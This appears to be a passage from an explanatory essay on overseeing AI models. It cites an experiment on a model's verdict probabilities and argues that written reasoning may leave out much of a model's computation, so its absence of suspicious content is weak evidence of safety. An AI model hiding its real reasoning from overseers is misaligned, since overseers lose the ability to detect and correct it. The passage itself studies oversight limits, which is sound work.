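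Seeing only the last step of a model's computation is no substitute for seeing the reasoning before it. Xu measured the probability one model gave each possible word as it wrote its verdict. The verdict it chose always had a probability above 99.99%. In all 57 cases where it wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely words. The model wrote its reasoning first and had already decided by the time it gave its verdict. An overseer who saw only these probabilities would conclude that the model had never considered "conflicting", but the probabilities can't show that.

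An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning may not know how much of the computation it leaves out, just as a buyer may not know whether the seller has an inspection report. A gap in the text is a reason for suspicion if the model can solve the problem only by writing out its steps. But if it can solve the problem without writing them out, a short and harmless explanation may be all there was to write, or it may be a small part of what happened. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate in either case, but its absence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.
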